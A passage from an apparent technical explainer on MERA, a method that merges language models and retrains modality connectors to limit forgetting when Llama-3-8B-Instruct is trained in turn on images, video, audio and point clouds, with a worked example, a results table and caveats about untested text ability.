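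For example, suppose the language model multiplies a connector's output by 1, and the correct result is 1. The old connector outputs 1. Training on a new modality raises the multiplier to 1.4, so the new connector learns to output 0.71. Merging the old and new language models gives a multiplier of 1.2, so the result is 1.2 for the old modality and 0.86 for the new one. Retraining both connectors to output 0.83 makes both results correct again.

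MERA does this by freezing the encoders and the language model and retraining all connectors on a small sample of data from every modality. Zhang and colleagues tested it by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on images, video, audio and 3D point clouds, in that order and in reverse. The table shows scores on earlier modalities, averaged over all stages, as a percentage of the scores of models trained on one modality alone.

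| Method | Images first | Point clouds first |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 59.8% | 49.0% |
| Replay of 10% of old data | 77.5% | 51.9% |
| Merging only | 90.3% | 70.0% |
| Realignment only, 10% sample | 87.9% | 71.9% |
| MERA, 10% sample | 101.0% | 93.4% |
| MERA, 1% sample | 97.9% | 84.4% |

Realignment alone raised the sequential model's scores by 23 to 28 points without changing the language model, which means that much of the apparent forgetting was recoverable. Some of the old knowledge may still have been damaged, because a retrained connector can compensate for some damage in the language model. The results come from single runs. Scores can exceed 100% because training on one modality can help with another, as images may help with video.

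MERA with a 10% sample took a little more compute than plain sequential training (61 GPU-hours for all four modalities, compared with 53) and did not slow the finished model.

All eight test sets involved images, video, sound or point clouds, so the scores don't measure how well the language model still handled text alone. Realignment can't repair that ability, because text enters the language model without passing through a connector. Only the merging step protects it, so a team using MERA should test text separately after every merge.
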